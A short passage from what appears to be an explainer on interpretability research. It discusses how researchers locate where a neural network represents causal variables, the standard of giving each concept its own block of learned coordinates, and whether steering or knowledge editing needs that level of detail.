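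Researchers also need to show where the network represents each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not show this. Its stricter standard gives each concept its own block of learned coordinates, so that changing the block corresponds to changing the concept.

How much of this is necessary depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right block of coordinates, because mixing coordinates within the block doesn't change the edit. They suggest that editing a single piece of knowledge, however, requires the individual variables.
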